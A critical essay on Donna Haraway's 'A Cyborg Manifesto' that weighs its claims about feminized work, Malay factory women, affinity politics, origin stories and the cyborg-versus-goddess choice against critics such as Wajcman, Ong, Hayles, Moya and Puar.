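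Haraway says new technologies make the homework economy possible but do not cause it. A firm can use a communications network to coordinate workers on several continents, but whether it does so to escape a union depends on its owners, the law and the union. Merchants were sending out cloth for women to sew at home long before electronics, which supports her claim. In *TechnoFeminism*, the sociologist Judy Wajcman (2004) still comes close to calling her a technological determinist, because the cyborg puts "enormous weight on technoscience as the motor of women's liberation". Haraway denies that technology causes exploitation, but this doesn't fully answer Wajcman's complaint, which is about Haraway's hopes for liberation. Wajcman also offers a simpler explanation of feminized work: employers want more service workers with conventionally feminine qualities.

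Haraway borrows the phrase "women in the integrated circuit" from Rachel Grossman, who wrote in 1980 about electronics workers. The phrase refers both to the women who assemble integrated circuits, or chips, and to a world in which home, work and government are as closely connected as the components on a chip. Haraway surveys seven places in this world: home, market, paid workplace, state, school, clinic-hospital and church.

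Haraway's survey consists mostly of lists, but an invented case can connect them. A single mother works from home, typing insurance claims at a terminal in her kitchen. Her hours are "flex time, part time, over time, no time". Electronic payments leave a record of what she buys. The state has cut her benefits and watches her more closely, and her children's school increasingly teaches what high-tech companies want. A doctor at the clinic tells her she has stress. A television preacher asks her for money, while her local church may be organizing against the arms race.

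The evidence for these claims is uneven. Haraway says that women in Silicon Valley are likely to be lonely and that communications technologies are eradicating public life, but she gives no data for either. On the homework economy, she mostly refers readers to Gordon and other researchers. Her clearest number is an estimate that women produce about half of the world's subsistence food, which comes from a paper the sociologist Rae Lesser Blumberg gave at Haraway's university in 1983. In a note, Haraway also cites the American aid agency's estimates that women produce about 90 per cent of rural food supplies in Africa and 60 to 80 per cent in Asia, and provide 40 per cent of agricultural labour in the Near East and Latin America.

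Some of these figures measure women's share of labour, and others their share of food production. In 2011 the economist Cheryl Doss argued that nobody can properly calculate women's share of food production where women and men farm together. Even if Blumberg's estimate is right, it shows only how much was at stake for women when new farming methods arrived. Haraway's claim that women were generally excluded from the benefits needs separate evidence.

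### Spirits on the assembly line

Haraway says that women in Southeast Asian electronics factories are "actively rewriting the texts of their bodies and societies". Her source is *Spirits of Resistance and Capitalist Discipline* (1987), the anthropologist Aihwa Ong's study of Malay factory women. Ong's *The Production of Possession* (1988) gives a more troubling account from the same research, which she carried out in Selangor, Malaysia, in 1979–80.

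The women worked eight-hour shifts six days a week, and most changed shifts every two weeks. Many spent hours looking through microscopes. They had to ask permission to go to the toilet, and in one factory foremen sometimes followed them to the locker room. Some women saw spirits in the toilets or through the microscopes, then screamed and fought the men who tried to restrain them. One such outbreak at an American-owned factory in 1978 involved some 120 operators. Managers closed the plant for three days and hired a healer to slaughter a goat.

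Ong interprets possession as a protest, since it let women rage at their supervisors without being blamed. A technician also told her that operators secretly broke machines. So Haraway is right that these workers were not passive. But Ong found that fear of spirits also made the women police themselves, which helped the company. Some of them called for more discipline or for Islamic classes. Managers treated possessed women as patients. One factory dismissed women after repeated attacks, saying they might electrocute themselves.

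These women were protesting because the factory had violated boundaries they cared about, including those between women and unrelated men and between human and spirit territory, whereas Haraway recommends pleasure in the confusion of boundaries. Their employers also still appealed to nature. An investment brochure described "the oriental girl" as "qualified by nature and inheritance" for assembly work. A doctor in Singapore advised handling outbreaks like a bacterial epidemic. Haraway's chart places natural sex roles and microbiology in the left-hand column, but some of the world's newest factories were using both daily.

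### Noise, stories and practical politics

Haraway's answer to the informatics of domination is a "struggle against perfect communication", by which she means "the one code that translates all meaning perfectly". If control depends on clear signals, people can resist it with noise. Taken literally, this is poor advice, because noise in engineering is random disturbance of a signal, and Shannon proved that suitable coding can make the resulting errors as rare as the sender likes, provided that the sender transmits at a rate below the channel's capacity.

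Mostly, though, Haraway means that people should tell stories with meanings no single code can capture. Her main example is Malinche, the Indigenous woman who interpreted for the conquistador Hernán Cortés and whom Mexican tradition often remembers as a traitor. Chicana writers have retold her story as one of survival through mastery of the conqueror's language. Cherríe Moraga does something similar in *Loving in the War Years* by mixing English with Spanish. Haraway wants such stories to recode "communication and intelligence to subvert command and control", the four elements of C3I.

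Retelling a story can change how people see themselves, which may help them organize. But a strike also requires everyone to understand its date in the same way. In one of the factories Ong studied, foremen stopped workers from talking to a possessed woman because they feared another outbreak of possession. The employer was interrupting communication when the workers needed more of it.

Haraway makes some practical proposals. She wants feminists to support District 925, a union of office workers that took up family and community issues as well as pay, and to work with women in science and with groups trying to convert military laboratories to other uses. These suggestions are sensible, but none of them depends on the idea of the cyborg.

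Wajcman thinks Haraway is much better at "evocative figurations" than at guidance for practical politics. In her later work, Haraway does recommend one procedure, the Danish consensus conference, in which panels of ordinary citizens debate technology policy. Wajcman approves of these panels but finds them "strangely pedestrian" as an example of cyborg radicalism. According to Times Higher Education's *Technophobes v. technomaniacs*, Carol Stabile made a harsher socialist attack on feminism reduced to a "privileged avant-garde gesture", with Haraway as the main target. Stabile's attack is unfair to an essay with so much about office workers and poverty. Wajcman's criticism is more accurate, because Haraway never shows how her images would help the union.

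### Networks and their owners

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006), in *Unfinished Work*, thinks the cyborg is the wrong unit for analysing a networked world because, however mixed its parts, it is still an individual that acts from one place. Hayles prefers the "cognisphere", Thomas Whalen's word for the worldwide system in which people and machines process information together. Most of its data passes between machines, and people are aware of only a small part of it. When someone pays by card, for example, computers at several companies may approve the payment before any person looks at it. Cabitza and colleagues (2025) similarly object, in a paper on AI, that the cyborg still reinforces a boundary between individual and community.

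Haraway partly anticipated this. She calls the cyborg a "collective and personal self", and her integrated circuit is a network. But most readers remember the pacemaker and the singing ship, which suggest a single body. Hayles's unit describes the card payment better. It is less useful for deciding whom to hold responsible when the computers wrongly refuse the payment, and Haraway cares a great deal about responsibility.

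In The Yale Review, O'Gieblyn credits Haraway with foreseeing insecure jobs, irregular hours and work that flows in and out of the home. O'Gieblyn's example is "ghost work", in which contractors, some paid two dollars an hour, label data to train AI. Subcontractors hire these workers all over the world, and the workers have little contact with one another, which makes it hard for them to organize. Haraway had warned that dispersal would make international opposition "difficult to imagine and essential for survival".

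O'Gieblyn is less impressed by the cyborg itself. She writes that the boundary between human and machine has become "practically invisible" now that academic reviewers often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a text, so people can hardly take pleasure in crossing it. This is partly Haraway's own point, since she had said that invisibility made the new machines dangerous. O'Gieblyn's stronger objection concerns ownership. Haraway wanted feminists to recode the systems around them, but companies own today's models and keep their workings secret, and even the engineers who build the models struggle to explain what they do.

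O'Gieblyn also argues that machine learning only recasts stories from the past, and so is opposed to the new ones that Haraway wanted. This is wrong as a general claim about machine learning. In December 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported in *Nature* that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic checker, had built a larger set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with no three in a line, than any mathematicians had found. O'Gieblyn's worry that writing tools steer people towards conventional wisdom could still be justified, since a company can sell a model capable of original mathematics and set it up to produce standard office prose.

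## Identity without origins, and why a cyborg rather than a goddess

Haraway's practical hopes depend on alliances between people as different as typists, engineers and women on assembly lines. Many feminists of the time tried to base such alliances on something all women share. Haraway thinks this search does harm, because any common ground a theorist picks will describe some women well and leave others out.

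### What women have in common

Haraway writes that nothing about being female "naturally binds women", and that there isn't even "such a state" as being female. The first claim is fairly easy to defend. A factory owner's wife and a woman on the factory floor can both become pregnant, but this gives neither a reason to support the other in a strike. The second claim, which her politics doesn't depend on, is much harder to defend because biologists define the females of a species by their larger sex cells.

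Women might still share a position that law and custom have given them. In the early 1980s, many American states protected a husband from prosecution for raping his wife, whatever her race or income. Such laws seem to support critics who object that Haraway denies women any common experience. She does say, however, that women's movements both discovered and "constructed" women's experience, which she calls fiction as well as fact.

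In Gane and Haraway (2006), *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?*, Haraway says of gender that finding out a category is made "doesn't mean to say it's made up". The term "sexual harassment" illustrates this, though the example is not hers. In 1975 activists in Ithaca, New York, took up the case of Carmita Wood, who said she had left her job at Cornell University because a physicist kept touching her. Other women had similar stories, and the activists coined the term to cover them all. The touching was real before it had a name, but the name let a secretary and a waitress complain of the same thing.

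### Labour, sex and what they leave out

Haraway criticizes socialist feminism, her own side, as well as its rivals. Marx thought that workers could see through capitalism because they did the labour it depended on, and socialist feminists claimed that women's unpaid work gave them a similar vantage point. Haraway credits these feminists with treating unity as something women must build. But they still treat labour as the essence of a person, and count other parts of life only so far as they resemble it. In her summary, which she calls a caricature, socialist feminists bring in reproduction by analogy with labour, sex by extension and race "by addition".

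A theorist who works out what housework means for "women" and only then turns to race will probably miss a conflict between some of those women. Angela Davis pointed out in 1981 that many Black women had long cleaned other people's houses for pay. A white housewife and her Black maid might scrub the same floor, but any rise in the maid's wages came out of the housewife's budget.

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in 1982 that men's sexual control of women defines what a woman is, much as Marxists hold that employers' control of work defines the working class. Haraway objects that a worker was somebody before he lost his product, whereas MacKinnon's woman "owes her existence as a woman to sexual appropriation". Haraway concludes that in this theory women do not exist as subjects, and only testimony about sexual violation can count as their experience. She accuses MacKinnon of "intentional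 erasure of all difference".

Haraway's word "intentional" is unfair to MacKinnon. In a footnote to the 1982 article, MacKinnon said that she hoped to include all women without violating the particularity of any woman's experience, and that any statement that failed to do so was wrong. Her method was consciousness-raising, in which women compare their lives and draw conclusions, something people who were not subjects could hardly do. Her theory also had practical results. She argued in a 1979 book that sexual harassment is a form of sex discrimination, and in 1986 the Supreme Court agreed, in a case brought by Mechelle Vinson, a Black bank employee whom MacKinnon helped to represent.

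Haraway's criticism of MacKinnon is more convincing on race. In 1990 the legal scholar Angela Harris argued that MacKinnon mostly confined race to footnotes and treated Black women's oppression as a more severe version of white women's. Harris's counterexample was rape, which had a history for Black women that MacKinnon's account did not explain, because white mobs had used rape accusations as a pretext for lynching Black men.

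In a note added after 1985, Haraway takes back part of her attack on MacKinnon. She admits to a "category error" in calling MacKinnon a radical feminist, since MacKinnon puts no adjective before "feminism", and calls her own critique "reductive". She attributes the error to her assignment, which was to write as a socialist feminist. She had praised Katie King, who warned feminists against sorting their movement into types in a way that made their own type look like its goal. In another note, Haraway concedes that her caricature of the two theories does this.

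### Affinity

Haraway's alternative is "affinity, not identity", meaning a tie that people form by choice and for a purpose. She takes her model from Chela Sandoval, a theorist of Chicana feminism, who called it "oppositional consciousness". Sandoval was interested in people who were left out of every available category. In Haraway's summary, a Chicana or a Black American woman could not speak as a woman, because "woman" meant white women, or speak for her race, because men filled that role.

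In 1976, for example, five Black women sued General Motors for discrimination, and a federal court ruled that they could sue as women or as Black people, but not as Black women. Their sex discrimination claim failed because the company had hired white women for years. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later used the case to introduce the term "intersectionality" for the way forms of discrimination combine.

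Sandoval thought that women in this position could base a political name on their exclusion. Women who call themselves "women of colour" share no ancestry, language or religion, so the name can only refer to a coalition. Harris, in *Partial Visions of Patriarchy and Fragmented Subjectivity*, treats the 1981 anthology *This Bridge Called My Back* as a landmark in the coalition's emergence. The editors, Cherríe Moraga and Gloria Anzaldúa, compiled it because white feminist organizations had "refused to address" their own racism.

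Haraway's other example is the Livermore Action Group. Its members formed affinity groups of perhaps a dozen people, and each group sent a delegate to a council that made decisions by consensus. Members had to agree on a target and on non-violence, but not on their reasons for protesting. A Christian could block the road because killing is a sin, and a Leninist because the warheads protected capitalism.

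In June 1983 police arrested about a thousand people at a Livermore blockade, and the county held them in tents at the Santa Rita jail. The court wanted to put them on probation, which would have discouraged further protests. Most of them refused to be arraigned until everyone got the same sentence, without probation. They did not need a common identity to hold out together, and after more than a week the court gave way.

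Haraway hopes that such a group can hold together "long enough to disarm the state", but the Livermore group faded in the mid-1980s and the laboratory still designs warheads. She also doesn't discuss a weakness of affinity, that people tend to choose others like themselves. Most of the Livermore protesters were white and middle-class, so a coalition formed by choice can leave out much the same people as a theory of womanhood does.

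The protest at the Nevada test site in May 1987 suggests one remedy. The government had taken the land from the Western Shoshone, so the demonstrators applied to Shoshone officials for permits to be there. When the police arrested them for trespassing, the demonstrators argued that the police were the trespassers. The alliance depended on a difference between its members, since only the Shoshone could give permission. In *Haraway’s Lost Cyborg and the Possibilities of Transversalism*, Bastian (2006) finds the same interest in cooperation between unlike partners throughout Haraway's later work.

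Unlike the Livermore protesters, who chose to risk arrest, nobody in Sandoval's coalition had chosen the treatment that made the coalition necessary. Haraway blurs this important difference when she calls "women of colour" a "cyborg identity". According to Puar (2012), in *I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess*, Sandoval herself has criticized Haraway for this. So has Malini Johar Schueller, who argued in 2005 that women of colour serve as a prosthesis for the cyborg myth. Schueller's wider complaint is that white feminists bring in race by analogy with whatever they are already discussing, then return to their original subject. Haraway had accused socialist feminists of much the same thing.

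Haraway's readers are partly to blame for the neglect of race in discussions of the cyborg. In *Prospects for a Materialist Informatics*, an interview with Haraway, Nakamura (2003) remarked that critics seldom discussed the cyborg's race, although the manifesto is clear that race matters. Haraway added that "race" doesn't fully capture national differences, such as where information workers live. These remarks answer the charge that she ignored race, but not Schueller's objection to how she used it.

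### Stories that begin in a garden

An origin story, in Haraway's sense, begins in unity, tells how people lost it and promises they will get it back. In Genesis, Adam and Eve live in harmony with God and nature until they eat the fruit, and Christians look forward to salvation. In psychoanalysis, an infant does not at first distinguish itself from its mother and has to separate from her as it grows up. In Marxism, people lose control of their own labour under capitalism and regain it under communism. Haraway credits Hilary Klein with showing that psychoanalysis and Marxism share this plot.

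Haraway objects to the part that women play in the origin story. If the story begins with union with a mother or with Mother Nature, the hero is whoever leaves, and woman is what he leaves behind and later longs for. In this story she has "less selfhood" than he does. Feminists who claim to be closer to nature accept this part and say only that it is the better one. Haraway also distrusts the story's ending, in which everything returns to dust, and she had reason to dislike such endings in a decade of nuclear weapons.

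Genesis fits Haraway's description better than Freud or Marx does. Freud traced the wish for union to infancy but didn't promise that anyone could satisfy it. Marx, in his notebooks of 1857–58, called it ridiculous to yearn for a return to an "original fullness". Friedrich Engels fits best among Marxists, because he believed in an early society that traced descent through mothers and called its overthrow a world-historical defeat of the female sex. So Haraway's complaint about the promised return is too broad, though she is on firmer ground about women's role at the beginning of these stories.

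The cyborg, by contrast, "was not born in a garden". It comes from weapons research and industry, origins nobody could want to return to. Haraway has to explain why it would serve anyone except generals and companies. She answers that illegitimate offspring are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins", and that their fathers are "inessential".

Haraway's best evidence for her metaphor of the unfaithful child is her own life. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government put money into science education, and she says this made a doctorate in biology possible for "an Irish Catholic girl". The policy was meant to produce loyal technocrats, but it also produced many dissidents. The metaphor works much better for engineers than for missiles, because only people can change their minds about whoever paid for them.

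The Global Positioning System shows why ownership matters as well as origin. The American military built it, and hikers and fishermen now use it for their own purposes. But until May 2000 the government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could put positions off by about a hundred metres. The system's military origin didn't fix its use, but its owner could still decide how well it worked for everybody else. Haraway's argument defeats the view that military technology is permanently tainted, but it doesn't show how people who don't own the technology can redirect it.

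In Gane and Haraway, Haraway names the electronic battlefield and the Bell telephone company as parents of the cyborg, and says that people had better inhabit its world "as more than a victim". She also stopped treating origin stories as something to escape. In an essay on dogs in *The Haraway Reader*, she says that these stories "have to be about fraught histories of consequential relationships". This position is better than that of the manifesto, which says that the cyborg has no origin story "in the Western sense" and then names its parents.

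### Malinche, four women and a salamander

Haraway finds origin stories without a Garden of Eden in the work of Chicana writers, above all in Moraga's *Loving in the War Years* (1983). Moraga writes about Malinche, who had lost her home before the Spanish arrived. According to the conquistador Bernal Díaz, her family gave her away as a girl, and she later came to Cortés as one of twenty women handed over after a battle. She translated between Nahuatl and Maya, and a shipwrecked Spaniard translated between Maya and Spanish. She had a son by Cortés, so Mexicans often regard her as the mother of a people of mixed descent.

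Haraway contrasts Malinche with Eve because Malinche's descendants have no time of innocence to remember. In Haraway's reading, Moraga also has no original language to recover, because conquerors brought both English and Spanish.

The literary scholar Paula Moya argued in a 1997 essay that Haraway misreads Moraga. She revised the essay for Moya and Hames-García's *Reclaiming Identity*. According to Moya, Moraga's main point about Malinche is that the story still hurts people, because Chicanas who want sexual independence risk being called traitors like her, and Haraway turns this into a cheerful lesson about "the power of the margins". Moraga also calls for a "theory in the flesh" that starts from facts such as skin colour and where someone grew up. Moya concludes that Haraway treats identity as something people can put on at will, so that anyone could become a woman of colour.

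Haraway doesn't hold that view. She writes that "terrible historical experience" forced people into consciousness of race, gender and class, and that nobody "originally" chose to be a cyborg. But her definition of affinity as kinship "by choice" encourages Moya's reading, and her phrase "stripped of identity" poorly describes Moraga, who writes as a Chicana and a lesbian throughout. Moya herself holds that a person's place in society shapes what she is likely to notice but doesn't determine what she will conclude. Haraway could accept this without giving up coalition.

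Joanna Russ's novel *The Female Man* (1975) makes the argument against natural unity more clearly than Haraway does. Four women from different worlds have the same genes. In Jeannine's world the Depression never ended, Joanna's is the America of about 1970, Janet's has had no men for centuries, and in Jael's world women are at war with men. When Jael asks the others to let her set up bases in their worlds, Jeannine agrees and Janet refuses. Having the same genes doesn't settle what they should do, so they still have to argue about it. Haraway remarks that even together the four "do not make a whole".

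Haraway's last image from biology is the salamander. When one loses a leg, cells at the stump multiply and form a new one, which is sometimes doubled or misshapen. She writes, "We have all been injured, profoundly. We require regeneration, not rebirth." Rebirth means starting again without a past, and most stories of it need a mother, whereas a salamander repairs the body it has. The image helps her less than she suggests, because it fits her argument only when the leg grows back doubled or misshapen. Usually the new leg is nearly perfect, which is the return to lost wholeness that she has just told her readers not to expect.

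Haraway hopes this regeneration might lead to "a monstrous world without gender", and earlier she calls the cyborg "a creature in a post-gender world". Some readers took her to mean that it no longer mattered whether someone was a man or a woman. In an interview reprinted in *The Haraway Reader*, she said she had "no patience" with the term "post-gender", and the interviewer reminded her that she had used it. She also said her cyborg was female because she wanted to take it away from the military and male science fiction writers.

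She accepts "post-gender" in one sense, where gender means an unequal system that sorts people into men and women and gives some of them rights over others' sexuality and childbearing, as the old law on rape in marriage did. A world without gender in this sense could still have men and women, but none would have such rights over another. This reading makes the hope much more plausible, although few people could have got it from the manifesto alone. In Gane and Haraway, she says that gender is "as ferocious as ever".

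### The goddess and the spiral dance

Many American feminists of the 1970s and 1980s worshipped a goddess, or used the word for a power in women and nature that male religions had suppressed. Ecofeminists, who hold that the domination of women and of nature are connected, often used the same imagery. Some believed that prehistoric Europeans had lived peacefully under a great goddess until warlike invaders arrived, which is the kind of origin story Haraway rejects. The archaeologist Marija Gimbutas gave this story scholarly support, but other archaeologists have replied that female figurines don't show who ruled.

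In her last sentence, Haraway says that she would "rather be a cyborg than a goddess". People often quote these words without the clause before them, "Though both are bound in the spiral dance". The spiral dance is a ritual of feminist witchcraft, and the Californian witch Starhawk named a 1979 book after it. The dancers join hands in a line, and the leader takes them towards the centre and then turns back, so that they all pass one another face to face. In a note, Haraway says that the dance "linked guards and arrested anti-nuclear demonstrators" at Santa Rita.

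The clause therefore puts cyborg and goddess in the same protest. Earlier in the essay, Haraway counts the women "spiral dancing in Santa Rita jail" among her "unnatural cyborg women". "Bound" can mean joined or tied up, and both meanings suit a dance in a jail. She may also have been thinking of the double helix of DNA, but this is a guess. By writing "I" and "rather", she states a personal preference between two partners in the dance, not a rule for other feminists. Elsewhere she is harsher, writing that "the 'goddess'" is dead along with God, but she immediately allows that both may be revived.

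Wajcman calls the choice between cyborg and goddess a false one. Puar agrees that there is no need to choose, since "there must be cyborgian goddesses in our midst". In Puar's view, the cyborg rests on the idea that technology determines the future, while the goddess belongs to a racialized myth of a matriarchal past. Puar also reports Dianne Currier's objection that anyone who makes a cyborg by adding technology to a body assumes the two were separate to begin with.

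Haraway had come close to Puar's conclusion in 2004. In the introduction to *The Haraway Reader*, she imagines a family of "cyborgs and goddesses working for earthly survival" and says she meant the manifesto to keep ecofeminism and technoscience together. This aim is easier to find in the clause about the dance than in the rest of the essay. She also has an answer to Currier in the same book, where she makes the relationship "the smallest possible unit of analysis", so neither partner has to come first.

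Haraway's preference for the cyborg over the goddess still reflects a real disagreement. A feminist can dance with goddess-worshippers and still think they are wrong about prehistory. The worshippers can reply that their belief didn't keep them out of politics, since many of them went to jail for blocking the road to a weapons laboratory. Van Dooren (2005), in *I would rather be a god/dess than a cyborg*, reverses Haraway's preference but still looks in her work for concepts that a Pagan politics could use.

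Other critics think Haraway has kept more religion than she admits. Robert Campbell argued in 2001 that she was offering a new religion of high technology. *I'd Rather be a Sinner than a Cyborg* (2003) considers whether the cyborg is a saviour, made partly in the image of a transcendent God, and traces the cyborg's origin to the Christian history of salvation. Graham (2022), in *Cyborg or goddess?*, asks whether admirers of the cyborg can blur the line between secular and sacred as readily as they blur others.

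These critics can cite plenty of phrases from the manifesto, including a "cyborg incarnation" and a feminist "speaking in tongues". But Haraway also writes that the machine is not to be "worshipped". In the interview in *The Haraway Reader*, she calls herself a "committed atheist" who is still deeply marked by Catholic theology, especially by the idea that believing in a name for God is idolatry. She takes the same attitude to her own inventions. Asked whether "cyborg" was the general term for all the hybrid creatures in her work, she said she was "much happier to demote it to one of the litter".
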